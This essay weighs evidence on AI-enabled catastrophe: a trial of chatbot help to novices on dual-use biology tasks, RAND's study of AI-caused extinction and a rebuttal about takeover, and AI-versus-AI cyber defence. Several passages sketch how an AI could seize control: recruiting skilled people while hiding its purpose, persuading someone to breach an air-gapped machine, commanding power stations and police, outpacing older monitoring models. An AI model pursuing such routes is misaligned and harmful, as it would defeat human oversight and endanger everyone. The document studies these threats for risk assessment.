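The most careful trial of whether AI helps people do dangerous hands-on work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Some could use leading chatbots, and the rest had only the ordinary internet. About four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five without them (6.6%). When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success by about 1.4. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

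The trial rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. If chatbots had raised the completion rate to 30%, the chance of four or fewer successes in a group of that size would have been less than one in a million. If they had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial this small would have detected the difference only about three times in ten.

Whether this result would hold for later models depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked knowledge or didn't know what to ask, better models should help them. If they lacked hands-on skill, better answers would help much less, and the finding would carry over to far more capable AI. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that people overrate the importance of such unwritten skill, and that safety assessments which treat it as a barrier may be falsely reassuring. They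 cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. His case shows that an amateur can succeed, but not how often, since nobody counts the people who tried and gave up.

This result with 2025 models is almost as likely if later models will help novices a great deal as if they never will, so it is only weak evidence for either view. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would be more informative. If the completion rate stayed near 5% while models kept improving at written biology tasks, the obstacle would very probably be manual skill. No such trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

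Even then, the finding would bear more on misuse by individuals than on takeover. An AI seeking control would need people or robots to do any laboratory work, and it would have good reason to recruit skilled staff instead of novices. A trial comparing experienced technicians with and without AI guidance would be closer to that case.

A software company can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it, but a vaccine against an unknown disease usually arrives months after the first cases. To cover every point in advance, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders would need measures that work against diseases nobody has seen, such as clean indoor air and good masks. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by removing hazardous data before training. In October 2026 AISI found that this was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training by users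 might undo it.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

A 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. It set aside doubts about how capable AI would become. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the study found that causing extinction would be possible but extremely difficult, and that disease was a bigger threat than the other two.

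The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the reasoning in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). People are too numerous and too widely spread for the world's nuclear weapons to kill them all. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000, many of them in isolated places. Making the whole planet too hot to live on would take an industrial effort that an AI would have to hide from everyone who monitors the atmosphere. Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control the relevant physical systems, get people's help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

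The argument about numbers is robust because it depends on where people live, not on how clever the attacker is. However, it assumes that the AI is limited to threats people already know about. It also sets a high threshold, though lower thresholds don't change the conclusion much. Under the definition in Rosenberg and colleagues' forecasting study, a world of 800,000 survivors would count as a catastrophe only if the population stayed below a million for a million years. Growing at 1% a year, it would pass a million in 23 years unless something limited its growth.

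Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI would take control first and kill people afterwards, if at all. Past genocides show that a state in control of a population can kill it with simple means, and an AI with permanent control would not need to hurry. The argument is sound about extinction. An AI that ran the power stations and the police could hunt down survivors over centuries, or leave everybody alive and never hand control back.

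RAND's study is therefore good evidence against extinction by a single sudden blow but only weak evidence against the takeover premise. However, the reply covers only what happens after the AI has won. Most of the requirements on Vermeer's list apply equally before then, because an AI also needs command of physical systems, human help and the ability to keep things running to seize control. Anyone who relies on the reply still needs to explain how the AI meets those requirements while people resist.

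### Against a stronger opponent

A test of GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have suggested that Zero Energy was secure, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra then beat Zero Energy every time. A network's resistance to today's AI is therefore poor evidence that it will withstand the next model, let alone a superhuman one. Similarly, the intruders that AI defenders have caught are poor evidence that they would catch a cleverer one, which might leave fewer traces.

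Defences are more likely to keep working against a superhuman attacker when they depend on something its skill cannot change, such as how widely people are spread across the world. Another example is software with a computer-checked proof that it contains no flaw of a certain kind. Even a superhuman attacker can't find such a flaw, so it has to look for something the proof left out, such as the hardware or the staff. A machine with no outside connection is also protected from remote hacking, but not from a person whom the AI has persuaded to carry something in. Organisations could protect their most dangerous systems in these ways, but doing this for everything would be slow and expensive.

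Most everyday defence will instead consist of AI guarding against AI, and whether it holds depends on which side has the better model. Defenders usually have newer models than criminals do, because open-weight models lag behind. In a takeover, the attacker could have the advantage, because it might be the most capable model in existence and people might trust only older models to guard against it.

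Researchers could measure how far a defender's AI can lag behind an attacker's. They would have the newest model attack a realistic network while successively older models defend it, and record how many months behind a defender can be and still keep the network both safe and working. The results with alias2-mini suggest that the tolerable lag varies a lot between networks. If defenders a year behind could protect most networks, and the tolerable lag grew with each generation of models, an AI would need an ever longer lead to break through, and the takeover premise would lose much of its support. If the tolerable lag shrank to a month or two, one successful training run might give an attacker a large enough lead.
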